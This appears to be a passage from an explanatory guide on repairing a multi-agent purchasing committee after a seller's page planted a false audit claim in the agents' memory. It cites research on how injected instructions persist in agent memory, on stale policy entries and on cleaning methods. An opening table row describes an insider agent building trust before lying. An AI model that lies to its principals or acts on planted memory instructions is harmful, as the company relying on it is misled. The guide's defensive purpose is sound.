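| Slowly earned trust | Have the insider advise correctly on many small purchases before it lies about Birch |

### Suspending the decision

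Suppose the committee has voted for Birch, and three days later the auditor replies that Birch failed. The owner withdraws the chair agent's permission to sign and blocks Birch's access to company data. Before changing anything else, the owner saves a copy of the messages, memories, ballots and ratings, because a hurried clean-up could destroy the evidence.

A suspension helps only if the company can still stop or reverse the action. The purchasing system could wait a week between the vote and the contract, then run a trial with invented personnel records before it releases real ones. If the company has a 30% chance each day of discovering a manipulation, it has a 51% chance of discovering it within two days and a 92% chance within a week. A second week would raise that to 99%. These chances depend on someone checking the decision during the wait. The short extension of Alder's contract would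 have to cover that period.

Technical limits can make more actions reversible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that even a fully compromised agent cannot delete a read-only file or one with independently stored versions. The same precautions also protect the records the owner needs for the repair. However, restoring a file does not undo a leak.

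### Removing false claims from memory

Expelling the agent that introduced a false claim would leave most of the repair undone, because the claim can remain after the agent is gone. The committee may also have no malicious member. In the audit example, a seller's page supplied the claim and honest agents spread it.

The owner therefore traces the claim back to that page, then forward to every message, note, rating and decision that relied on it. Searching for the word "audit" could miss some of these, because the cost agent may have stored only "Birch saves us $20,000", a conclusion that depends on the company not having to pay for its own audit.

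Deleting the first stored copy may not be enough either. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one malicious instruction in a tool's output and followed a single agent through later tasks, testing it with five memory systems. The agent sometimes obeyed the instruction and stored a record of doing so, which created a new copy. When the instruction resurfaced in tasks from the same field, the agent retrieved at least one of these new copies 18–40% of the time, depending on the memory system. This rose to 37–63% after the researchers tuned the instruction to each system.

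The agent carried out the original instruction in 8–21% of later tasks and the tuned version in 9–46%. In a separate test, each agent worked across several fields and already had about 50 ordinary conversations in its memory. The tuned instruction affected at most 5% of later tasks in that test, but with one memory system it still took effect at least once in 45% of runs. Both instructions were hidden commands, so a plain false claim might spread differently.

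Many memory systems keep outdated entries but mark them as invalid. Shen and colleagues tested whether agents still act on such entries by storing a cancelled company policy alongside its replacement in five memory systems. Two systems returned the cancelled policy with its mark available to the application, though one did so only after the researchers turned off a protective setting. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts only reduced the rate to 37.2%, because the text they received did not show which policy was outdated. Filtering out cancelled entries before the agents saw them reduced it to zero.

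The committee's owner should therefore move tainted entries from the shared minutes and each agent's private notes to a separate archive that the agents cannot search.

A record of sources makes poisoned entries easier to find. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memories, compared seven ways to clean a store containing 30 poisoned entries. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64 on a scale where doing nothing and erasing the whole store both score zero. But no automatic method could remove a false instruction from an otherwise useful entry without destroying the useful part. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) identifies the same difficulty. If a note reads "Birch handles our tax codes and passed its audit", a person should check the first half and rewrite the note.

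An owner who has no record of where the agents' memories came from can still look for memories that change the agents' behaviour. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks suspicious memories by estimating how much each contributed to a harmful result and how unusual its links to other memories are. Removing the highest-ranked memories substantially reduced attack success, but the method needs a harmful result to start from.

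An agent should save each new memory with its source. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal by the security company Forcepoint to record where each memory came from and whether a user confirmed it. A new memory that contradicts an old one would wait for the user's approval. After a repair, that rule could also protect a false memory that the owner had missed, because the correction would be the newer memory and would need approval.

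### Recalculating ratings and deciding again

The owner next asks the rating service to remove Birch's proven fake ratings and recalculate every score from the remaining ones. Correcting only Birch's score may not be enough because, in a system like EigenTrust, its inflated score would also have given extra weight to its ratings of other suppliers. If the manipulation is discovered after the committee has rated Birch, the owner should withdraw that rating too and warn buyers who may have relied on it.

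Trust within the committee also needs repair, because agents that endorsed the audit may have gained influence and an agent that doubted it may have lost some. The owner can restore the trust weights from before the false claim arrived, then update them using later results that did not depend on that claim.

A new committee should make the decision again. Its agents start without the old discussion, private notes or result, and read the original documents instead of their predecessors' summaries. The owner blocks the planted page or labels it as false, because the new research agent could otherwise find it and repeat the error. The owner also rechecks the shortlist and replaces any model or outside supplier that may have caused the problem.

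The owner can check whether the repair worked by running the paired test, giving the same cases to agents using the repaired memory and to agents using a copy saved before the false claim arrived. Some cases should depend on Birch's audit without mentioning it, such as next year's security budget. If the repaired group still favours Birch more often than the other group, some trace of the claim probably remains. The owner should repeat the comparison after several weeks of ordinary work, since agents may not retrieve a missed entry until a later task needs it.
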